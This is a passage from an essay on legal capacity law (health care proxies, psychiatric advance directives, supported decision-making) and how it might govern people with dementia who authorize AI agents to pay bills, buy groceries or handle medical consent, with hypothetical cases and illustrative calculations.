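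The mother has to object to the finding that she lacks capacity. "My foot is only bruised" might be an objection to the finding, or only to the surgery. The difference matters less in New York. Kietzman (2020), in *"Act Now" Healthcare Proxies*, explains that a patient there can object to either the finding or the proxy's decision, and that her objection prevails unless a court overrules it. This rule protects a patient whose proxy is wrong about her wishes, but it could delay an urgent amputation.

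Users of AI agents have no comparable procedure. Nobody has to examine a user before her agent acts, or tell her that it is now making decisions she can no longer make.

### Proxies who act while the patient can still decide

An AI agent is more like a proxy whose authority begins immediately. New York has debated this kind of proxy for decades. In 1987 a state task force recommended that a proxy's authority begin only when the patient loses capacity, and the legislature adopted that rule. Five members of the task force dissented. They wanted patients to be able to appoint a proxy who could start immediately, and to take as much part in decisions as they wished.

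In 2008 New York passed a law for a trial of such proxies among people with developmental disabilities. It called for an illustrated form in fifth-grade English, with a box to tick if the proxy should "act now". The proxy could then make decisions only in direct consultation with the patient and her doctor. The patient's decision would prevail if she and the proxy disagreed, and the consultation had to be recorded in her medical notes. According to Kietzman, the state agency never produced the report on the results that the law required. He favours the "act now" option, which Alaska, Hawaii, Maine and New Mexico already had when he wrote.

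An "act now" proxy can learn what the patient wants while she can still correct him, much as Kim hoped a "concurrent proxy" would. The patient also avoids a formal finding that she lacks capacity, which might exclude her from the discussion. The disadvantage is that nobody has to notice when she can no longer meaningfully agree. A woman who used to argue with her son about her medicines may gradually start nodding at whatever he proposes, and the notes will record a consultation each time. Her doctor could notice the change, but there may be nobody to notice when a user starts approving whatever her AI agent suggests.

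### Who can dismiss a delegate?

Under the uniform act, revoking an appointment takes the same abilities as making one. The drafters give the example of someone who can't follow a complex medical decision but knows she has fallen out with her sister and no longer wants her as proxy. She can revoke the appointment in any way that makes her intention clear, such as telling a nurse. The act presumes she can do this, just as it presumes she can appoint a proxy.

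In Ontario, too, anyone capable of granting a power of attorney is capable of revoking it. This works well for personal care, where the test is short, but the test for granting a property power is longer. A woman who no longer knows roughly what she owns may fail it, and so be unable to dismiss a proxy who is stealing from her. She would then depend on a court or on someone else who could challenge him.

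Rejecting a default surrogate is easier. Under the uniform act, a patient can disqualify one even if she lacks the capacity to make any advance directive, as long as she clearly communicates that she does not want that person deciding for her. The woman with gangrene could exclude the husband she left years ago by saying "Not him." The drafters reason that a patient without capacity may still have a strong sense of who makes her uncomfortable.

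The law on psychiatric advance directives often makes revocation harder. These documents let people with mental illness say in advance how they want to be treated in a crisis and, if they wish, name a proxy. Srebnik and Kim (2006), in *Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives*, found that 21 American states had laws specifically about these directives. All but five barred people from revoking a directive while they lacked capacity. Lawyers call this a Ulysses clause, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. In most of these states, the same incapacity both activates the directive and prevents revocation, so a patient cannot revoke it while it is in use.

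Of 106 people who had made directives, 57% did not want to be able to revoke them while incapacitated. Over 487 crises, nobody revoked a whole directive, but in 105 (22%) people changed their minds about a specific instruction, most often about going to hospital. Srebnik and Kim recommend letting people choose whether their directive will be revocable, as Arizona and Washington did.

In the same group, 58% also chose their own trigger for the directive, usually the use of crisis services or admission to hospital. Srebnik and Kim mention heavy spending over a short time as another possible trigger, since it can be a sign of mania. Software could detect such spending quickly. A user with bipolar disorder might instruct her AI agent to refuse large purchases for a week after a spree, even if she insists.

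A Ulysses clause is easier to justify for mania than for dementia. Someone who recovers from a manic episode can say whether she is glad that others held her to her instructions, and can change them before the next episode. A person with dementia will probably never be able to review the arrangement. If she becomes distressed every time the dot speaks to her, the fact that she liked it two years ago is little reason to keep it running, but somebody still has to make sure her electricity bill gets paid.

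### A year with an AI agent

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old widower with early Alzheimer's disease lives alone. In January he gives an AI agent standing access to his bank account and tells it to pay his bills and deal with anything else that comes up.

| Month | What happens | Who could notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| January | The dot pays the gas, phone and insurance bills. He reads his bank statement and understands it. | He could |
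| March | The dot pays the phone bill twice. He sees this on his statement and has it corrected. | He does |
| June | He stops opening his statements. The dot makes no mistakes. | Nobody who regularly looks at the account |
| August | A caller persuades him to give $600 a month to a fake charity. He no longer knows how much money he has. The dot makes the first payment on the 15th. | The bank or the dot's provider, if either looks for unusual payments |
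| October | His doctor tells his son that he can no longer manage his money. The payments continue. | The son knows about the decline but not about the dot |
| December | The son visits, opens the post and finds five payments, a total of $3,000. | The son does |

The widower stopped supervising the dot in June, at least two months before he made a decision he could not understand. A test of his capacity in June might have found nothing wrong. Many people with excellent memories also never read their statements, but they can start if something worries them.

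A human delegate would probably have done better in August. A neighbour paying the bills would have heard about the charity and might have asked questions. He could have kept his legal authority until somebody told him about the doctor's finding, in October or later, but he would have used his common sense before then.

An AI agent could also raise the alarm. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) used storyboards of such situations to explore what adults with and without cognitive impairment might want from AI agents. In one, an agent tells an older woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large amounts of money. In another, it reports someone's overspending to a spouse. In a third, it notices unpaid bills and recommends automatic payment. That would get the bills paid, but the person would have one less occasion to look at them.

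Alarms of this kind would often be false. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 older users lose the ability to manage their money in a given month, and software detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 16 people who need help and 49 who don't, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. That may be accurate enough to justify a phone call from a relative, but not to cut someone off from their money.

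Stopping the dot is harder than noticing the problem. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes checks on AI agents that handle money, including establishing who can pause the agent, revoke its access or dispute what it has done. The only such person in the household is the widower, who may have forgotten how. His son could help him disconnect the dot. If the father refuses, the son has no authority over the account simply because he is his son. The son can warn the bank and the provider, and may have to ask a court to appoint someone. In Florida that request could suspend a power of attorney held by a neighbour, but it would not by itself disconnect any software.

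### Limits, expiry dates and a human backup

Several safeguards could reduce the loss of $3,000. This table assumes that each one works alone:

| Safeguard | Loss by December | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of $200 a month on payments to anyone new | Up to $1,000 | The caller talks him into raising the limit |
| Access that expires every three months, with a conversation before he renews it | $1,200 | Renewing takes only a click |
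| Access that covers only payments to listed companies | $0 | He adds the charity to the list |
| An alert to his son about anyone new, with the power to pause payments | $0 to $600 | His son ignores the alert, or is the one exploiting him |

The figure for expiry is based on renewals on the first of April, July and October. By October the dot would have made two payments, and whoever spoke to the principal might discover that he did not know what they were for. If people lose capacity at random times, the average gap before the next renewal would be about six months with annual renewals and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

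The principal's bills still need to be paid after an AI agent's access expires. A durable power of attorney can continue without a time limit because a human proxy can take over when the principal can't act. An AI agent's access can safely expire only if someone else is ready to take over, or if the agent keeps the authority to pay a few essential bills.

Credentials limited to particular tasks are stricter than a spending limit. South and colleagues propose giving an AI agent separate credentials for separate parts of a user's life, so that a service can reject actions outside the relevant part. The widower's dot might have a credential for household bills but none for gifts. It then could not pay a new plumber when a pipe bursts unless somebody could approve the payment. Zhang and Xu require a power to revoke access, but that is of little use to a man who no longer remembers that he has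 a dot.

Having to approve each purchase by thumbprint, as in OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, would not have protected the widower in August, because he wanted to give the money. The time limits that OpenAI expects to offer later could work like an expiry date, but how much they helped would depend on what he had to do to extend them.

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a more cautious design. A named human must approve consequential actions within their own area of responsibility, and each approval has a defined scope and an expiry date. Each task has a named owner and a backup in case the owner doesn't respond. The system records the capacity and wishes of the person with dementia separately from what the software has permission to do. A program checks these records before any action goes ahead, but it does not judge capacity itself. In the widower's case, the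 protection this offers would depend on somebody updating his record in October. If the doctor told only his son, the program would keep relying on the information from January.

The widower can undo most of these safeguards himself, which suggests that he should need a second person's agreement to loosen a limit or add someone to the list. He should still be able to tighten a limit or stop the dot alone. If he chooses this rule in January, it works like a mild Ulysses clause. As the second person, his son would have less power than a proxy, because he could block payments but not pay himself. He could still use that power to bully his father, so the father needs some way to replace him.

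The widower could also grant his son a durable power of attorney over his property. The son could then keep the dot as his own tool, read the statements and take responsibility for what it does. In Ontario, the widower would first have to pass the longer test about what he owns and how a proxy might misuse it. He could probably pass in January, but if he waited until October he might fail, and his son would have to ask a court for permission to manage an account that the dot was already using.

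## How much should a person understand before authorizing an AI agent?

Nobody checked what the widower understood in January, when he gave his dot access to his bank account. A check could have taken several forms, and there are also ways to protect him without one. The main possibilities are:

| Answer | What it would ask of the user |
|---|---|
| Proxy test | To know what the AI agent is and that it will act for her |
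| Decision test | To be able to make the underlying decision herself |
| Rising test | To understand more when the AI agent has wider powers or could do things that nobody can undo |
| Human first | To be able to choose a person, who then authorizes and supervises the AI agent |
| Limits on software | Very little, because only suitable AI agents may do the task, whoever the user is |

Nobody seems to have defended any of these in print as a rule for users whose capacity is in doubt. Each extends an existing argument about something else, such as health care proxies, contracts or app permissions.

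### Would the test for a proxy be enough?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the proxy test some support. It argues that someone who is entitled to use a website should ordinarily be free to use it through an authenticated AI agent, which needs no right of its own because it only exercises the user's. A man with dementia is still entitled to use his bank's website, so on this principle he could presumably send an agent there. But the argument is aimed at websites that block AI agents, and being entitled to use an account doesn't show that he has the capacity to authorize an agent.

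*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, the storyboard study, reports interviews with 16 healthy older adults and nine people with memory problems, each accompanied by a caregiving relative. One 70-year-old woman with memory problems wanted her "bot" included in the legal documents about how she would live her last days, which is close to making it her proxy. She did not expect this to be easy, and compared it to making a will, which a lawyer would not let her do once she was mentally impaired.

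Other participants' comments showed why the proxy test might not protect them. A healthy woman of 80 called the agent objective, unlike a son who might be trying to take away her freedom. Most participants thought relatives would find it harder to suspect an agent of ulterior motives than to suspect a person. But the company behind an AI agent may profit from the agent's recommendations. A user could correctly say what the dot is and that it will act for her, and still believe that nobody has an interest in what it does, a mistake people rarely make about a son.

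### Must the user be able to decide for himself?

The decision test is closest to current American law, which treats an AI agent's purchase as the user's own act. It ensures that nobody can use software to do something he could not validly do himself. But it would exclude many of the people who have the most to gain from an AI agent.

In Kim's study, about 20 more people in every 100 could appoint a proxy than could consent to the drug trial. If the gap were similar among users of AI agents, requiring the decision test instead of the proxy test would exclude about 20 more users in every 100.

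Pattison and colleagues think AI agents could help ordinary people with tasks such as challenging unfair charges and managing subscriptions, the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. A 76-year-old woman in the storyboard study who cares for her husband said they could not afford to hire anyone. With a cheap and reliable helper, they might have time to go to the movies.

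In the same study, many healthy participants did not want an agent yet, and some feared that adopting one would make them more likely to develop dementia. Participants with memory problems were more willing. Under the decision test, therefore, many people who don't want an AI agent would be allowed to authorize one, while many who do want one would not. The study was small, and participants were reacting to drawings of future technology, so real products may disappoint them. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, an interview study of people with dementia and their caregivers, reports critics' concerns that assistive technology could subject people to constant surveillance or create new kinds of dependence.

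Disability-rights advocates object to the decision test on principle. In a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, Bach and Kerzner point out that many people with significant intellectual, cognitive or psychosocial disabilities cannot pass the usual test of understanding and appreciating a decision, and so may lose the right to have their choices legally recognized.

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, her power to hold rights and make choices that the law recognizes. It argues that the state must never deny a person legal capacity because she lacks mental capacity, and should give her support instead.

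The committee objects that testing whether someone can understand and weigh information presumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. The frequent disagreements among Kim's five psychiatrists give this objection some support. The committee also objects that authorities apply the test in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities.

That second objection is especially strong for AI agents, because providers do not test other users at all. Even experts might do badly on such a test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that practitioners often understand AI agents mainly through what they can see, and that how closely they watch an agent depends partly on how tired or busy they are. If a tired programmer may connect an AI agent to his bank account without explaining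 how it works, it is hard to justify requiring an explanation from a woman because she has a diagnosis.

The committee's position could also make it harder for the woman with gangrene to cancel the $9,000 piano. A finding that she lacked capacity could let her cancel it. If the law treated her order like anyone else's, she would need another ground. The committee wants safeguards against undue influence, which it identifies by signs such as threats, deception and manipulation. But nobody manipulated her into buying a piano, and the committee also insists on a right "to take risks and make mistakes".

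A defender could reply that the law should let every buyer return an expensive purchase within a few weeks. That would protect her without anyone assessing her mental capacity, but it would not recover savings that an AI agent had already sent to a swindler abroad. Scholars dispute the committee's reading of the Convention, and Ontario, England and the American states still use tests of mental capacity.

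### Help before a test

Both sides can agree that a person should get help before anyone concludes that she cannot decide. In supported decision-making, she chooses people to explain her options, talk them through with her and communicate her choice, but she makes the decision herself. Eighteen American states and the District of Columbia had laws on supported decision-making by 2024, according to Paul (2024) in *Dementia Research*.

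*The combined supported decision making model*, a proposal for psychiatry, makes support the first step of an assessment. The doctor tests the usual four abilities only if concrete signs of incapacity remain after the patient has had help. With an AI agent, support might mean letting someone watch it place two or three real orders before asking her what it does. She might easily follow this even if she could not follow a verbal description.

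Berridge and Turner (2024), in *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, set a precedent for helping people with dementia make decisions about technology. They tried a tool for this with 29 people living with dementia and their carers. The tool covers companion robots and devices that collect sound, images or location data. They say many people wrongly assume that someone with mild or moderate dementia cannot or does not want to take part in such decisions. *Adopting assistive technologies for the support and care of people with mild dementia*, an interview study, likewise recommends information tailored to their needs. It found that people with mild dementia adopt technology partly to keep their independence and avoid it partly because they fear losing control.

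The AI agent itself could perhaps be the supporter. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis describe a human supporter as a mental prosthesis, which supplies the thinking a person needs to pursue her own idea of a good life. Software might seem to fit that description better than a relative does, because a relative has plans of her own.

McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, reject the comparison with a prosthesis. They think support should be a collaboration in which the helper cannot dominate the person. Others dominate her, in their sense, if they have the power to redirect or frustrate her decisions without regard to what she cares about. To prevent this, they propose that:

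- the helper must be able to justify a decision publicly in terms of what she cares about;
- she must have a chance to contest both the decision and the helper's role, and nothing in her behaviour may suggest that she is contesting them;
- she must have regular opportunities to confirm that the helper is still right for her;
- she may reject a helper without giving a reason.

McCarthy and Howard are writing about medical decisions by people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, whose helpers are human. A dot could meet some of their conditions. It could ask its user every month whether she still wants it, and accept a no without demanding a reason. But its provider could change how it treats her without asking, so she would remain exposed to domination even if the provider never abused that power. McCarthy and Howard also want third parties, such as a doctor or social worker,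 to challenge a helper whose account of a person's wishes doesn't match what she has expressed, and someone would have to do the same for a dot.

A software supporter might also underestimate her. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports on a study that asked five popular AI models to write stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The models consistently portrayed the characters with disabilities as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision. These were stories rather than advice, but a model with the same tendency when advising a user might steer her away from a choice she is able to make.

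Human supporters can do this as well, and Paul says nobody has a systematic way to check whether a supporter's advice was unbiased and left the person free to choose. One advantage of an AI agent is that its conversations can leave a record. If the niece and the dot each talked a man into changing banks, a reviewer could read what the dot told him but would have to rely on the niece's memory of what she said.

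### Asking for more as the powers grow

The rising test adapts the sliding scale that Appel proposed for health care proxies. An assessor examines the person's capacity more closely when the AI agent could do more damage or when nobody could reverse the damage.

Users already think roughly this way. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, found that they gave it wide latitude with advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. When they regretted delegating, they objected more to unauthorized actions than to wrong answers. Zhang and Xu similarly want extra confirmation for high-risk actions.

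But people can confirm a decision without understanding it, as the widower's gifts to the fake charity show. Frequent requests may even make things worse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that asking for consent to every decision would fail, because cookie banners have already taught people to click without reading. A rising test therefore has to check what the person knows, and it can do so only occasionally.

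Zhang and Xu set a standard of knowledge intended for every account holder. For an authorization to be explicit, the user must know which AI agent she is authorizing, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. This is much more than the uniform act requires of a patient who appoints her daughter as her proxy. If websites enforced the standard strictly, many people with excellent memories would also fail it, so it would not single out people with dementia.

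It is also hard to tell from a request how much power the user is giving the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who delegate a task to an AI agent also hand over considerable authority over how to do it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant reservation. The agent sends her address to one restaurant, can't get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant still has her address. An assessor who knew only that she wanted dinner would not see that the task involved an irreversible disclosure. The threshold should therefore depend on what the agent can technically do with its access, which is often more than the user has in mind.

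### A person first, or safer software

"Human first" uses the low threshold only where the evidence and the law support it. The user chooses someone she knows, and that person learns how the AI agent works, sets its limits and reads the statements. Many caregivers in the storyboard study would welcome this role, because they felt responsible for their relatives and wanted control of the agent.

The people with memory problems whom they cared for hoped an agent would speak up for them, apparently because they worried instead that the relatives deciding for them might not know or follow their wishes. A healthy participant described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend feared that her son would stop loving her if she hired another lawyer. If the son also controlled her AI agent, she would lose an independent source of help.

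Other people have nobody suitable to choose. Sim and colleagues say they experimented with an AI agent that plans future care partly because more people now lack a reliable human proxy. A public official could serve as proxy for large decisions, as in Ontario, but is unlikely to supervise somebody's grocery orders. It also seems insulting to require someone to find a human supervisor before software may buy their bread.

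Limits on software avoid that insult because they apply to everyone. The closest published proposals are for duties of loyalty and certified AI agents, and the Convention gives them some indirect support. Community Living Ontario's *Assessing the legal, regulatory and policy basis for supported decision-making* (2024) quotes the Convention's rule on safeguards, which requires measures relating to legal capacity to be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular review by an independent authority. The arrangement has to meet these requirements, not the person. An AI agent that earns money from shops, has no end date and answers only to its provider would do badly against them.

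However, universal limits take choices away from people who could handle them, and a careless limit could hurt disabled users most. For example, a law that barred AI agents from sending hospitals any message about treatment would block messages from a stroke patient who has made his own decision but needs an agent to put it into words.

### Questions to ask the user

An assessor who wanted to apply a rising test, or a family deciding whether to set up a dot, could adapt the questions for choosing a proxy. Nobody has tested the following version with people who have dementia:

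| Question | Good enough answer about groceries | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do for you? | "It buys my food, up to eighty dollars a week." | Moye and colleagues on what it means to let someone else decide |
| What might it get wrong? | "It could buy the wrong things and not tell me." | Ontario's property test, on misuse of authority |
| Who makes money from it? | "The company I pay, and maybe the shop." | Ontario's care test, on genuine concern |
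| How would you stop it? | Pressing the right button, or "I'd ring my niece." | The rules on revoking an appointment |
| Who else would notice a mistake? | "My niece checks the account on Sundays." | British Columbia's requirement of a monitor |

The assessor should ask with the dot's screen in front of them both, after the user has had a chance to try it, and again on another day. A user who cannot describe how to stop the dot may still be able to show how. Even if she answers this question correctly, she may have less control than her answer suggests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a second AI agent working on the same task may carry on as if she had not withdrawn her consent. Zhang and Xu would require withdrawal to cancel the agent's credentials and halt anything it has started.

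A wrong answer should not always count against the user. Plenty of healthy people could not say who makes money from their AI agent, so the assessor should tell her and see whether she still wants the agent. If nobody else would notice a mistake, the family or the provider needs to find somebody who would. A helper can also take over stopping the agent. The user herself then only has to be able to say what the agent can do and what it might get wrong.

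Researchers could test the questions by giving people with mild dementia a series of simulated orders, some with deliberate mistakes. If people who answer the questions well notice no more mistakes than people who answer badly, the questions are useless as a test, though they might still be a good way to explain the product.

Providers would also have to decide whom to ask. Asking only people with a diagnosis is the discrimination that the UN committee objects to. If providers asked everyone about every permission, people would probably click through without reading, as they do with cookie banners. One compromise is to ask all users the questions, but only when a user gives an AI agent a power that could cause a large or permanent loss.

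### Groceries, savings and a new knee

A retired bus driver of 77 has mild dementia and lives alone. He trusts his niece, who visits on Sundays. He would like a dot to do three things:

- **Groceries:** order food from one supermarket for up to $80 a week, a limit that his card enforces.
- **Savings:** move his $40,000, which earns 1% interest, to whichever bank pays best. At 3% he would gain $800 a year.
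- **Treatment:** answer the hospital's messages about a knee replacement, including the one that asks for his consent.

He answers the questions about groceries well, and adds that the dot once sent him the wrong bread. He first says nothing can go wrong with his savings because the dot is a computer. After his niece explains, he sees that the money could end up in the wrong place, but by the next day he is less sure. He thinks the dot will only arrange his hospital appointments.

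The rule for appointments applies here too: the probability that the authorization is sound must exceed *A*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the harm of wrongly honouring it and *R* the harm of wrongly refusing it. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Groceries | Savings | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| *R* | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability required | 1/4 = 25% | 12/15 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |
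| Probability that he knows what the dot is and that it will act for him | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability that he understands what it can do and might get wrong | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Probability that he could make the decision himself | 90% | 30% | 20% |

The rule cannot tell the assessor which of the last three rows to use. It says how sure he must be that the man has the necessary abilities, but the proxy test, the rising test and the decision test disagree about which abilities are necessary. They give these results:

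| Answer | Groceries | Savings | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision test | Yes | No | No |
| Rising test | Yes | No, unless he narrows the power | No |
| Human first | His niece sets it up | His niece sets it up, if he can validly give her power over his property | His niece decides, if he appoints her |
| Limits on software | Yes | Yes, if the dot can make only safe transfers | No, and nobody else may do it either |

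He gets his groceries under all five, though under "human first" he has to wait for his niece. Refusing would do more harm than getting the wrong bread a few times, since the shopping helps him keep living at home.

The tests disagree most about the savings. Under the proxy test, a man who thinks a computer cannot make mistakes may hand it $40,000. Under the rising test he may not, because 60% is less than the required 80%. But suppose the dot could move money only between accounts in his own name, and the bank held each transfer for a week and told his niece. A mistake would then cost him little more than some interest, so *A* might fall from 12 to 2 and the required probability to 40%. His authorization would now pass the rising test. It would still fail the decision test, because there is only a 30% chance that he could compare the accounts himself, even though that is what he wants help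 with.

The dot can consent to the operation only under the proxy test, and under current law the surgeon could not rely on that consent anyway. *R* is small because his niece can decide instead if he makes her his health care proxy. If he had no niece, refusing the dot might mean months of pain while a court found someone to decide. *R* might then be 12, and the required probability would fall from 90% to 18/30, or 60%. He would still fall short, but the rule makes it easier to entrust surgery to software the more isolated a patient is. For a patient with no relatives, appointing a public guardian would be better than lowering the threshold.

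The UN committee could still object to the arrangement for the savings, because the bus driver must accept a narrower power than his neighbour, who has no diagnosis but may misunderstand computers just as badly. The bank could answer this objection by applying the same limits to every customer's AI agent. The bus driver would then get his extra interest without an assessment, but his neighbour would have to wait a week for his transfers.
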